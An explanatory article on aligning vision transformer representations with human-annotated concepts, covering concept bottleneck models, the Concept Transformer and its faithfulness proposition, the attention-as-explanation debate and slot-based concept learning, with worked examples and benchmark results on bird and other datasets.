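# Concept-based explanations for vision transformers: aligning image representations with human-annotated concepts

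## Vision transformers, concepts and the case for aligning them

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches, turning each patch into a vector and combining information across the vectors through an operation called attention. It outputs a class, such as a bird species or the grade of a disease. To get from image to class, the network computes millions of numbers, none of which has a name that an ornithologist or a radiologist would recognise.

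Concept-based explanation aims to describe what a network computes in terms of concepts, which are properties with human names that many images share, such as "red wing", "furry" or "cyst". One line of work trains the vision transformer itself so that some of its internal numbers correspond to concepts that people have marked in the training images. Researchers call this aligning the network's representations with the concepts. They hope that an expert can then check a decision against properties they would cite themselves, and correct any that the network got wrong.

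### How a vision transformer processes an image

The transformer was first developed for language, where it processes a sentence as a sequence of vectors, or tokens, one for each word or piece of a word. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible, mainly by treating patches of an image like words.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 14 across and 14 down. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, the red, green and blue intensities of its pixels. The network multiplies this list by a matrix learned in training to produce a vector of fixed length, called the patch token. The token has 768 numbers in the standard model, ViT-Base, and 1,024 in the larger ViT-Large.

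The patch token does not yet contain any information about the patch's position in the image. The network therefore adds a position embedding, a vector specific to one place in the grid and the same for every image. The network also learns these vectors during training. They initially carry no information about rows and columns, so the network has to learn every spatial relation from scratch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in the trained models, neighbouring patches had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column.

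The model adds one more vector, the CLS token (short for "classification"), in front of the 196 patch vectors, making the sequence 197 vectors long. The CLS token doesn't correspond to any patch and starts from the same learned value for every image. After the last layer, it serves as a summary of the image, and a small classifier computes the class from it alone.

The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in ViT-Base and 24 in ViT-Large. In each layer, self-attention moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to their input instead of replacing it, so each token changes incrementally through the layers.

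For self-attention, the layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices to obtain three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacking these vectors for all tokens gives three tables, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the operation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. The product $QK^{\top}$ compares every query with every key, and an entry is large where the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the entries from growing merely because the vectors are long. The softmax function turns each row of the table into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by $V$ then gives every token a weighted average of the values of all tokens. Suppose the token over a bird's beak gives a weight of 0.6 to the token over the eye and spreads the other 0.4 across the remaining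 196. What it takes in from this step is then mostly the value of the eye token. The formula also works when the queries come from one set of vectors and the keys and values from another. That variant is cross-attention, and it offers a way to compare patches with concepts.

A layer runs several of these operations, called "heads", side by side, each with its own matrices, and merges the results. ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so a single image produces 144 tables of 197 by 197 weights, or about 5.6 million weights. Anyone can inspect these weights, but they relate positions to positions, and no single weight represents a concept such as a wing or a cyst.

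Attention can also span the whole image, even in the lowest layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance over which attention heads gathered information and found that some heads in these layers already drew on most of the image, while others drew on nearby patches. The average distance grew with depth. By the last layer, the token at a given place in the grid may therefore hold information from anywhere in the image. This makes it harder to tell whether a "beak" score rests on the beak, because a token's evidence may come from elsewhere in the image.

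Convolutional networks, the older standard for image recognition, are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer has almost no such assumptions built in and needs more training data to compensate. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, vision transformers trained without strong regularisation scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pre-training on some 300 million images, the largest vision transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a convolutional network trained on the same images. Almost no dataset with concept annotations is close to that size, so researchers normally take a pre-trained vision transformer and adapt it to their own, much smaller dataset.

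### Concepts and the ways people annotate them

Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) wanted computers to describe objects as well as name them. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, they used concepts for parts ("has head"), shapes ("is cylindrical") and materials ("is furry"). For vision transformers, the difference between spatial and global concepts matters more. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025) separate the two in *ASCENT-ViT*, a method for aligning vision transformers with concepts. Spatial concepts, such as a bird's curved beak, have a location in the image, while global concepts, such as the bird's size, describe the whole image and can't be captured by a single patch.

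Training a model on concepts requires a record of which images show them. Class-level labels take the least effort to make. Each class gets one list of concepts, and every image in the class inherits it. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such lists for birds by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", all crow photographs got it, even those in which a branch hid the wings.

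An image-level label takes more work, because an annotator has to look at each picture and note what is there. Two birds of the same species can then have different lists of concepts, which is correct when males and females differ in plumage. Annotators may also note how sure they are. In the bird dataset that most of this research uses, they rated their certainty from 1, for a property they could not see, to 4, for one that was definitely there.

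Neither label contains a location, but keypoints and masks do. A keypoint is a single pixel position for a part, such as the tip of the beak, usually with a note on whether the part is visible. A mask marks every pixel that belongs to the concept. Laid over the 14 by 14 grid, a keypoint picks out one patch and a mask picks out every patch the concept covers, so the choice between them matters a good deal for a wing but hardly at all for an eye.

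Labelling images with concepts costs more as the labels become more detailed. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) identifies the cost of labelling every image as a basic difficulty of the field and describes a substitute that several groups have adopted. A language model proposes the list of concepts, then CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, scores each image against each concept. These scores replace human labels, but they are only as reliable as CLIP and may not reflect what an image shows.

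### Four datasets

CUB-200-2011, the standard benchmark, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes how crowdworkers annotated them. Workers answered 28 questions about each bird, which yield 312 yes-or-no attributes, including 15 for belly colour. Five workers per image also clicked on 15 body parts, and the median click for each part is its keypoint. Because the individual attribute labels are noisy, most studies use the version prepared by Koh and colleagues, who took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes voted present in at least ten species. Caltech (2011), which hosts the dataset, warns that its photographs overlap with ImageNet, so a network pre-trained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of the test images.

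Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) contains 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal. Xian, Lampert and colleagues introduced it in *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) because an earlier collection had images they could not make public. Its 85 attributes are assigned to whole classes, not to individual images. According to the dataset's page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA, 2017), they come from a table of animals and properties that Osherson and colleagues published in *Cognitive Science* in 1991, about 25 years before the images were collected. AwA2 also does not mark where attributes appear in an image. Sinha and colleagues made masks for ten of the concepts with Segment Anything, a general-purpose model for outlining objects.

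aPascal/aYahoo (often aPY) contains images of everyday objects from 32 classes. Twenty classes, such as dogs, buses and sofas, come from an existing benchmark, and Farhadi and colleagues found the other 12 through Yahoo's image search. Crowdworkers labelled each object with 64 attributes and agreed 84% of the time. The Yahoo classes resemble the benchmark classes but combine attributes differently. For example, "wheel" and "metallic" correlate at 0.71 in the benchmark classes but at 0.17 in the Yahoo classes. *Zero-Shot Learning* lists 15,339 images in total, while Sinha and colleagues use a processed version with 14,350 images and 20 attributes.

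KiTS, the Kidney Tumor Segmentation challenge, is the medical dataset of the four and consists of CT scans. The original task is to outline tumours and cysts. Sinha and colleagues drew 10,000 images from it, used "kidney", "tumour" and "cyst" as the concepts, and kept a fifth of the images for testing. The dataset includes the outlines, so every concept has a mask.

### The concept bottleneck model

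The simplest way to tie a network's decision to concepts is to make the network compute the decision from them. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) does this in two parts. The first, $f$, takes an image $x$ and returns a score for each of $k$ concepts. The second, $g$, predicts the class from those scores alone, giving $\hat{y}=g(f(x))$. (This notation follows Sinha and colleagues; Koh and colleagues swap $f$ and $g$.) In Koh and colleagues' study of knee x-rays, $f$ estimated ten features that radiologists use, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and $g$ predicted the severity of osteoarthritis from those ten numbers.

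Almost any network can become a CBM. Koh and colleagues resized one layer so that it had exactly $k$ units and added a penalty that pulls each unit towards one annotated concept. When both parts train together, the quantity to minimise for each training image is

$$L_Y\big(g(f(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_C\big(f_j(x),\,c_j\big).$$

$y$ is the true class and $c_j$ is the annotation for concept $j$. $L_Y$ measures the error in the predicted class, $L_C$ measures the error in a concept score, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept errors. A large $\lambda$ keeps the scores close to the annotations, while a small one allows them to change in whatever way helps to predict the class. Koh and colleagues also trained $f$ and $g$ separately. In their "independent" version, $g$ learns from the true annotations, and in their "sequential" version, it learns from the scores that an already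 trained $f$ produces. Either way, people annotate concepts only for the training images, because the trained model predicts the scores itself.

A list of concepts may leave out part of what distinguishes the classes, in which case the bottleneck should reduce accuracy. Margeloiu and colleagues raised this possibility in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). Koh and colleagues found that the effect on accuracy depended on the task. On the knee x-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3, the jointly trained CBM had a typical error of 0.418, slightly lower than the 0.441 of the same network without concepts. On the birds, it named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% without concepts and 24% for the independent version. These were all convolutional networks, but the recipe applies unchanged to a vision transformer, because $f$ can be any network that turns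 an image into scores.

With a bottleneck, correcting a concept can affect the predicted species. One of their comparison models had no bottleneck and predicted concepts and species side by side from the same internal features. It had the lowest error on the birds, at 16.2%, but if a birder changes "red wing" to "black wing", the predicted species stays the same because it never depended on that score. In a CBM, $g$ recomputes the species from the altered list.

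### Training for alignment, or explaining a finished model

Most explanation methods leave a trained network unchanged and try to identify what it relies on. Sinha and colleagues call this backward alignment, in contrast to forward alignment, where a model learns concepts during training. The advantage of backward alignment is that the model needs no retraining and keeps its accuracy.

The most familiar result is a heat map, which scores every pixel or patch by its influence on the output and displays the scores over the image. This can show where the influential pixels are, but not which property of them mattered. A bright patch on a wing could reflect the wing's colour, pattern or shape, or some texture for which birders have no word. In *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022) list among the main criticisms of such methods that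 they operate on low-level features rather than on anything a person would use as a reason.

Concept vectors answer that complaint. The analyst collects examples with and without a concept, say striped and unstriped animals, records the network's internal activations for each, and fits a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The direction it finds is the concept vector, and the analyst can then measure how far a new image lies along it. The method assumes that the network has formed something like the concept on its own. Koh and colleagues tested this by fitting linear probes of the same kind to their ordinary networks. The probes got 9% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. On the knee x-rays, the correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the bottleneck models. They also point out that, even with an accurate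 probe, knowing the direction for "narrow joint space" does not tell anyone how to change the activations so that only this concept changes, and without such a change it is hard to test whether the concept affected the diagnosis.

Rigotti and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which convince a person, from faithful ones, which reflect what the output really depends on. A heat map centred on a bird's head will look right to most birders whether or not the model's output depended on the head. Training on annotated concepts pushes a model towards explanations in the experts' vocabulary, which makes them more plausible, but their faithfulness depends on how the model computes its answer.

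### The case for alignment in five premises and a conclusion

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, identify two promised benefits of concept bottleneck models besides accuracy: a person can inspect a decision through the concepts that produced it, and can correct the decision by correcting the concepts. These also motivate attention-based methods for vision transformers. Suppose a model names a species partly because it gave a high score to "curved beak". A birder sees in the photograph that the beak is straight and lowers the score. The argument that this correction should help has five premises (1 to 5) and a conclusion (6).

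1. The annotation records what the image shows. If the label for a training photograph includes "curved beak", then a curved beak is there to be seen in that photograph, and if the label leaves it out, there is none.

2. Concept scores match the annotation on new images. The usual measure is concept accuracy, the share of concepts that the model gets right on pictures it did not train on. Koh and colleagues treat it as the first sign that a model's concepts and the experts' concepts are the same.

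3. Each score depends on the region that shows the concept. The pixels of the beak raise or lower the score for "curved beak", and markings elsewhere that happen to accompany curved beaks do not. Farhadi and colleagues described the alternative in 2009: a "wheel" detector trained on cars, buses, trains and motorbikes may learn "metallic" instead, since metal surrounds every wheel it has met, and then fail on a wooden carriage. Checking this premise takes keypoints or masks, because a plain label contains no region to compare with. For global concepts the relevant region is the whole image.

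4. The class prediction uses the image only through the scores. For Saralajew and colleagues this is the constraint that defines a concept bottleneck. It excludes any side route from image to class. On a strict reading it also excludes leakage, which is information about the class that travels inside the concept scores or vectors without being part of what the concepts name.

5. All this survives changes to the image. The scores stay accurate and keep their grounds when someone rotates or crops the photograph. They also do so under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training images and those met in use, such as a new background or another hospital's scanner.

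6. So an expert's correction improves the prediction, and does so for the expert's reason. When the birder lowers the score for "curved beak", $g$ moves away from the curved-beaked species because it treats that number as evidence about the beak. The reason matters as well as the result. Since $g$ learns what a score means from the values it receives in training, a score that really tracked the species as a whole would have taught it to treat "curved beak" as a sign of the species, and the birder's judgement about one beak would then enter the calculation as a claim about something else.

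## How attention can link image patches to named concepts

An ordinary concept bottleneck model gives one score per concept for the whole image, so a birder who doubts the score for "curved beak" can't tell which part of the picture produced it. The Concept Transformer, which Rigotti and colleagues presented in 2022, computes its scores by comparing every patch with every concept, so each score comes with a map of the patches that raised it. Several later methods keep most of this design.

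### From patches to concepts to a class

The Concept Transformer replaces only the last part of a network, the classifier. It takes $P$ patch tokens from the vision transformer and holds one learned vector, called a concept embedding, for each of $C$ concepts. These embeddings start as random numbers and, once trained, are the same for every image.

Cross-attention compares the two sets, with a query $q_p$ from each patch token and a key $k_c$ and a value $v_c$ from each concept embedding. The attention weight of patch $p$ on concept $c$ is

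$$\alpha_{pc}=\frac{\exp(q_p\cdot k_c/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{c'}\exp(q_p\cdot k_{c'}/\sqrt{d})}.$$

The weights form a table $A$ with one row per patch and one column per concept, and each row adds up to one. Averaging a column gives the relevance score of that concept for the image:

$$\gamma_c=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\alpha_{pc}.$$

A learned matrix, $O$, turns the value vector of each concept into one number per class. Call these numbers $\beta_{ci}$, the weight of concept $c$ for class $i$. The total for a class, its logit, is then

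$$\ell_i=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}[AVO]_{pi}=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\gamma_c\,\beta_{ci},$$

and a softmax over the logits gives the class probabilities.

The values here come from the concept embeddings, whereas in a vision transformer's self-attention layers they come from the image's tokens. $\beta$ is therefore fixed after training, and the image can affect the class only through the $C$ relevance scores. Rigotti and colleagues describe the result as a multinomial logistic regression, the standard linear model for choosing among several classes, with the relevance scores as its inputs. This makes the model similar to a concept bottleneck whose second part is linear.

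Suppose an image has only two patches, the model knows three concepts, and there are two species, A and B.

| | Red wing | Curved beak | Black eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of patch 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Attention of patch 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Relevance (average) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weight for species A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight for species B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The logit for A is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, and the logit for B is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The softmax turns the difference of 0.4 into a probability of 0.60 for A. Setting the relevance of "red wing" to zero lowers the logit for A to 0.2 and leaves B at 0.6, so the probability of A falls to 0.40. Removing "black eye" instead doesn't change the probabilities, because it counts equally for both species.

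### Proposition 1 and its limits

The effect of removing "red wing" is an instance of a general result that Rigotti and colleagues proved. The preferred class of a concept $c$ is the class with the largest weight $\beta_{ci}$, assuming that no other class ties with it. Their Proposition 1 states that setting $\gamma_c$ to zero always lowers the probability of the preferred class.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $k$ be the preferred class of concept $c$, and let $s_i$ be the part of the logit for class $i$ that comes from all the other concepts. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{\gamma_c\beta_{ck}}$ gives

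$$\Pr(k)=\frac{e^{s_k+\gamma_c\beta_{ck}}}{\sum_i e^{s_i+\gamma_c\beta_{ci}}}=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_i e^{s_i-\gamma_c(\beta_{ck}-\beta_{ci})}}.$$

With the concept removed, the probability is $e^{s_k}/\sum_i e^{s_i}$. The numerators are the same, but every term in the denominator for a class other than $k$ is smaller when the concept is present, because $\gamma_c$ is positive and $\beta_{ck}$ exceeds $\beta_{ci}$. The probability of $k$ is therefore higher with the concept.

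This is why the explanations are called "faithful by design". The guarantee covers the step from relevance to class, the fourth premise of the case for alignment, and it holds whatever the relevance scores measure. It would still hold if the patch that gives 0.7 to "red wing" lay over a branch, or if the token responded to the species as a whole. The class also doesn't depend on where a concept appears. Swapping the two attention rows in the example, so that the beak patch attends to the wing concept and the wing patch to the beak concept, leaves every relevance score and both logits unchanged.

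The removal is also slightly artificial, because relevance scores always sum to one, so one score cannot fall to zero in the model without others rising. For example, if two concepts favour species A, with weights (1, 0) and (3, 0) and relevance 0.5 each, species A has a probability of 0.88. Setting the first score to zero lowers this to 0.82, as the proposition requires. But if the first concept's attention shifts to the second, the probability rises to 0.95. For the same reason, the proof does not quite support the claim in Proposition 1 that a concept's relevance correlates positively with the probability of its preferred class. It shows that the probability rises with the score when all other scores stay fixed, but the other scores also change from one image to the next. The same problem arises when an expert corrects a single relevance score, since the others would have to change to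 keep the sum at one.

The equations also describe only one attention head, while the experiments used several, and the published code averages the attention over heads before showing it to the user. This average can hide which class a concept supports, because each head has its own weights. Suppose that "red wing" supports species A in one head and species B in another. An image with attention of 0.8 in the first head and 0.2 in the second has the same displayed score, 0.5, as an image with the two values reversed, yet the concept supports A in the first image and B in the second. The proposition still applies to each head separately, but not to the average that users see.

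### Training attention to match the annotations

Nothing described so far makes the first concept embedding stand for red wings. Left alone, the module would learn whichever $C$ directions best separated the classes. The names come from the explanation loss. From the annotations, Rigotti and colleagues build a table $H$ of the same shape as $A$, containing the attention each patch ought to give to each concept, and penalise the difference:

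$$L_{\mathrm{expl}}=\lVert A-H\rVert_F^2,\qquad L=L_{\mathrm{cls}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{expl}}.$$

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all entries. $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the annotations. If patch 1 in the example shows a red wing and patch 2 a curved beak, the target rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first row of $A$ differs from its target by (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which adds 0.14 to the explanation loss. The second differs by (0.1, −0.4, 0.3), which adds 0.26. The total is 0.40, and training lowers it by moving more of each patch's attention onto its annotated concept.

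The penalty can tie a concept to a location in the image only if the annotations mark that location. For the bird images, Rigotti and colleagues therefore used two modules in parallel, one comparing the patch tokens with the spatial concepts and the other comparing the CLS token, which summarizes the whole image, with the global concepts. They averaged the two modules' logits, so each class's logit was still a weighted sum of relevance scores. The global module has only one row of attention, so each weight in it is a concept's relevance score, and there is no map over the image.

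Because of this penalty, Rigotti and colleagues call the explanations plausible "by construction". But the penalty applies only during training, so how well attention matches the annotations on a new image has to be measured.

### Concepts that compete for attention

The softmax in the formula for $\alpha_{pc}$ runs over the concepts, so each patch's attention weights sum to one. This makes sense if a patch shows exactly one concept. If a patch shows two and $H$ contains a 1 for both, the best possible attention is 0.5 on each, which still adds 0.5 to the explanation loss.

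Hong, Kim and colleagues (2024) use a similar attention step in *Bi-ICE*. On one patch of a photograph of a Brandt's cormorant, their model gave "black leg" a score of 0.66 and "grey leg" 0.31, leaving 0.03 for all the other spatial concepts. They note that the leg area does contain some grey. But the two scores don't show whether the model found weak evidence of grey, or strong evidence of grey but even stronger evidence of black.

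Competition matters more for global concepts because many of them apply at once. In aPascal/aYahoo, the collection of everyday objects, an object has about 20 of the 64 attributes on average, but some have only 2 and others have 43. If attention spreads evenly over the attributes that are present, each receives 0.5 when there are 2 and about 0.02 when there are 43. A low score can therefore mean that a concept is absent or that many others are present too. Because a relevance score is a share of attention, not the probability that a concept is present, comparing it with a fixed threshold can mislead.

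Background patches pose the opposite problem. A patch of sky shows none of the concepts, but its attention weights must still sum to one. The explanation loss is lowest when such a patch spreads its attention evenly. For example, suppose a 14 by 14 grid has 95 spatial concepts, and one patch shows a black eye while the other 195 show nothing annotated. In the best case, the eye patch puts all its weight on "black eye" and every other patch gives each concept 1/95. The relevance of "black eye" is then about 0.0156, with 0.0051 from the eye patch and 0.0105 from the other patches. An absent concept has a relevance of 0.0105.

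An even spread of attention does little harm, because it adds the same amount to the logits for every image. But the classification loss also favours any uneven spread in the background patches that helps predict the species. The model could then recognise a seabird partly from how the water patches distribute their attention over beak shapes and leg colours.

Other designs avoid the competition by scoring each concept independently. *ViConEx-Med* (2025), a model for medical images, gives each concept its own token inside the transformer and averages the numbers in that token to get a score. It trains the scores with a loss that treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no question, so several concepts can score high for the same image, or all can score low.

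### Experiments with the Concept Transformer

Rigotti and colleagues first tried the module on handwritten digits, with the ten digits as concepts and "even" or "odd" as the class. Trained on 7,000 images, the model was right 99% of the time, with or without the explanation loss. With 100 to 500 images, the explanation loss raised accuracy by around five percentage points. The explanations can also help diagnose errors. In one case, the model classified an 8 as odd. The digit looked rather like a 9, and the attention scores showed that the model had put more weight on "9" than on "8".

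For the birds of CUB-200-2011, they kept 108 of the 312 attributes. They kept an attribute if at least nine species each showed it in at least 45% of their photographs. In the paper's table, the model reached 88.0% accuracy with the explanation loss and 76.9% without it, a difference of 11.1 points, but the paper gives the gain as 8.2 points in the text and 8 to 9 in the introduction. The table is probably right, because when Hong, Park and Pavlic reran the model in *Concept-Centric Transformers* (2023), they got 86.4% and 75.4%, a difference of 11.0 points. Sinha and colleagues later reran it as a baseline for their multi-scale method.

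Both figures come from models that contain the module, so the gain does not show that concepts improve on ordinary training. Hong, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a plain ViT-Large on the same birds, without concepts, and reached 87.7%. The training set-ups differ, so small gaps mean little, but a Concept Transformer with annotations seems to do about as well as an ordinary vision transformer, and one without them does much worse. This suggests that the explanation loss mainly recovers accuracy that the model would otherwise lose by including the module.

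On aPascal/aYahoo, where all the attributes are global, Rigotti and colleagues varied the weight of the explanation loss and measured the squared error between attention and annotation.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Concept error | Accuracy, aPascal/aYahoo | Accuracy, aPascal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2463 | 61.2% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.1152 | 60.1% | 85.1% |
| 1 | 0.0855 | 61.3% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 0.0737 | 61.5% | 85.8% |
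| 5 | 0.0596 | 61.2% | 85.4% |

The concept error fell to about a quarter of its starting value (described in the paper as a roughly tenfold drop), while accuracy stayed within a point and a half. The model could learn the attributes with almost no loss of accuracy, but learning them did not help it name the objects. Class accuracy is therefore not evidence of whether a model has learned its concepts, since the first and last rows are equally accurate on the combined dataset.

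Some apparent concept errors were gaps in the annotation. For a photograph of a car, the model attended to "wheel", "door" and "shiny", which were correct but missing from the labels. Other errors were real but informative. When the model mistook a bottle for a person, the high-scoring concepts included "head", "torso" and "skin".

To test whether attention was related to the model's decision, Rigotti and colleagues started from an empty image and inserted the patches one at a time, beginning with those that gave the most attention to any single concept. The chance that the model recognised the bird reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 when the order was random. The attended patches therefore carry more useful information than average. However, any method that can tell bird from background would also pass this test, which does not check whether the patches attending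 to "red wing" show a red wing. Another test, on a single picture, came closer to checking this. When the researchers recoloured a red cardinal blue, attention moved from "red forehead" to "blue forehead", and the prediction changed to indigo bunting, a blue species.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

When Rigotti and colleagues published the Concept Transformer, language researchers had been arguing for three years about whether attention weights explain a model's output. The language models in that debate processed text word by word and used attention to weight each word. Many papers showed these weights as highlights on the text and treated the most strongly highlighted words as the reason for the output.

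Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They argued that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They checked both on classification and question-answering tasks, mostly with recurrent networks that read the text in both directions before applying attention. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. In one negative review, the word "waste" received the highest weight, but they found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and left the prediction unchanged at 0.01, on a scale where 0 is negative.

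In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that no actual model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for a new set separately for each text. A model learns its attention and its other parts together, so a fair test would train a whole model to give the same predictions with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models and found that their attention differed less from the original than the detached weights had. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights (F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the newly trained models' weights. So the original weights held information about which words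 mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that a second explanation does not refute the first.

Both sides had results that depended on the task. On news articles, Wiegreffe and Pinter found that fixing all weights to be equal cost less than one point, and they dropped those datasets because attention can't explain a decision that does not need it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training worked for classification but failed to produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. By then the argument had its own survey, by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*

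Rigotti and colleagues accept that attention is not a fail-safe indicator, citing Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They add that relying on it is riskiest in deep networks, where decisions depend on several tokens interacting. To address this, their Concept Transformer allows only an average and a weighted sum after the attention step, because attention weights become hard to interpret when later layers process them further. The weights also refer to concepts rather than raw inputs.

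This answers part of the objection. If every patch gave every concept the same weight, as in the equal-weights test, every image would have the same logits and the model could only guess. Attention is therefore necessary in this model. Whether different attention can give the same prediction depends on the number of classes. In the example with species A and B, relevance scores of (0.2, 0, 0.8) give A the same 0.60 as the original (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), although "black eye" now has the highest score and "curved beak" has a score of zero. When a model has many concepts and only two outcomes, as in many medical tasks, a great many sets of scores give the same probability. The model does compute one set from the image, as Wiegreffe and Pinter would point out, but the prediction alone gives no reason to prefer that set.

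The objection still applies to the patches. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement, about 0.65 instead of 0.37 on the film reviews, when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately before the attention step. In the recurrent network, the vector at "waste" already contained information from the rest of the review. Patch tokens likewise contain information from the rest of the image after 12 or 24 layers of self-attention. In a Concept Transformer, the link from image region to concept is therefore less direct than in the simpler network, although the link from concept to class is just as direct.

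### Learning concepts with little or no annotation

The explanation loss requires annotated training images, ideally labeled patch by patch. Other models are designed to discover the concepts during training. They build on slot attention, in which a fixed number of learned vectors, called slots, attend to the image and each gather features that belong together.

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this in BotCL, which runs on a convolutional network. Each concept has a learned prototype that the model compares with every position in the image. If a concept is absent, its attention is close to zero everywhere, so the model can represent its absence. For each concept, BotCL adds up the attention over all positions and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A single linear layer then predicts the class from the scores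 alone.

To make the concepts coherent without concept labels, Wang and colleagues added a contrastive loss, which pulls the scores of two images together if the images share a class and pushes them apart otherwise. Further penalties apply when a concept looks different from image to image or when different concepts look alike. On the birds, BotCL with 50 concepts reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for the same small network without concepts. Accuracy dropped with more than 200 classes, and training tended to fail when there were too many concepts.

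They then asked crowdworkers to describe the discovered concepts by choosing phrases from a list. Workers found a consistent visual element in 87% of the responses on birds, compared with 95% for regions that the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Two workers chose the same phrase 53% of the time (60% for the hand-marked regions). In an experiment with artificial images, where the true concepts were five known shapes, one learned concept often covered several shapes. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues forced the concept scores closer to 0 or 1, and they suggest that the scores had been encoding details such as the area a concept covers, as well as whether it is present.

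The Concept-Centric Transformer (Hong, Park and Pavlic) combines slots with the Concept Transformer. A set of concept slots attends to the patches, with a softmax over the slots so that they compete for each patch. Each slot is then updated using an average of the patches, weighted by its attention to them, and the process repeats a few times. The final slots replace the Concept Transformer's fixed concept embeddings, and the patches attend to them in the same way. The explanation loss is optional. A sparsity loss, which penalises attention spread over many concepts, can be used with or without annotations.

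They compared the two designs on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 groups. The models had to predict the group, and the 100 fine classes served as concepts, so "people" was a class to predict and "boy" a concept. The Concept Transformer predicted the right group for 92.1% of the images but gave the most attention to the right concept for only 73.3%. For at least 18.8% of the images, it therefore predicted the right group while attending most to the wrong concept, for instance by attending to "baby" in a picture of a boy and still predicting "people". The Concept-Centric Transformer scored 93.0% on groups and 83.4% on concepts. The gap in classification accuracy between the two designs was far wider without concept annotations. On 200 classes of ImageNet, the Concept Transformer reached 27.0% and the Concept-Centric Transformer 83.7%, compared with 83.3%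 for the plain ViT.

Bi-ICE follows the same plan, with updates running from patches to concepts and back. Hong, Kim and colleagues tested whether its concept scores matter to the output by removing concepts one at a time, most important first. On 50 bird species with 20 unannotated concepts, accuracy fell faster than when they removed concepts in random order, and it rose faster when they added the important ones first. The test gives empirical support for the step from concept to class, which Proposition 1 supports by proof for the Concept Transformer.

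On the full set of 200 bird species, the published accuracies are:

| Model | With concept annotations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Transformer, Rigotti and colleagues | 88.0% | 76.9% |
| Concept Transformer, rerun by Hong, Park and Pavlic | 86.4% | 75.4% |
| Concept-Centric Transformer (on a Swin Transformer) | 91.2% | 90.9% |
| Bi-ICE (on ViT-Large) | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| ViT-Large, no concept module | – | 87.7% |
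| BotCL (on the much smaller ResNet-18) | – | 74.0% |

With slots, annotations add only 0.2 or 0.3 points, so the large gain that Rigotti and colleagues reported seems specific to their module. Part of the slots' accuracy may come from a looser link between concept and class. Hong, Park and Pavlic state that their model satisfies Proposition 1 and is therefore faithful by design, which is correct within a single image. But the slots have absorbed content from the image, so the values, and hence the weights $\beta_{ci}$, change from one image to the next. The slot for "red wing" can favour a cardinal in one photograph and a tanager in another with the same relevance score. The slot's contents can therefore carry information about the species that the displayed scores don't show, and the fourth premise no longer holds as it did for the Concept Transformer, whose embeddings are fixed.

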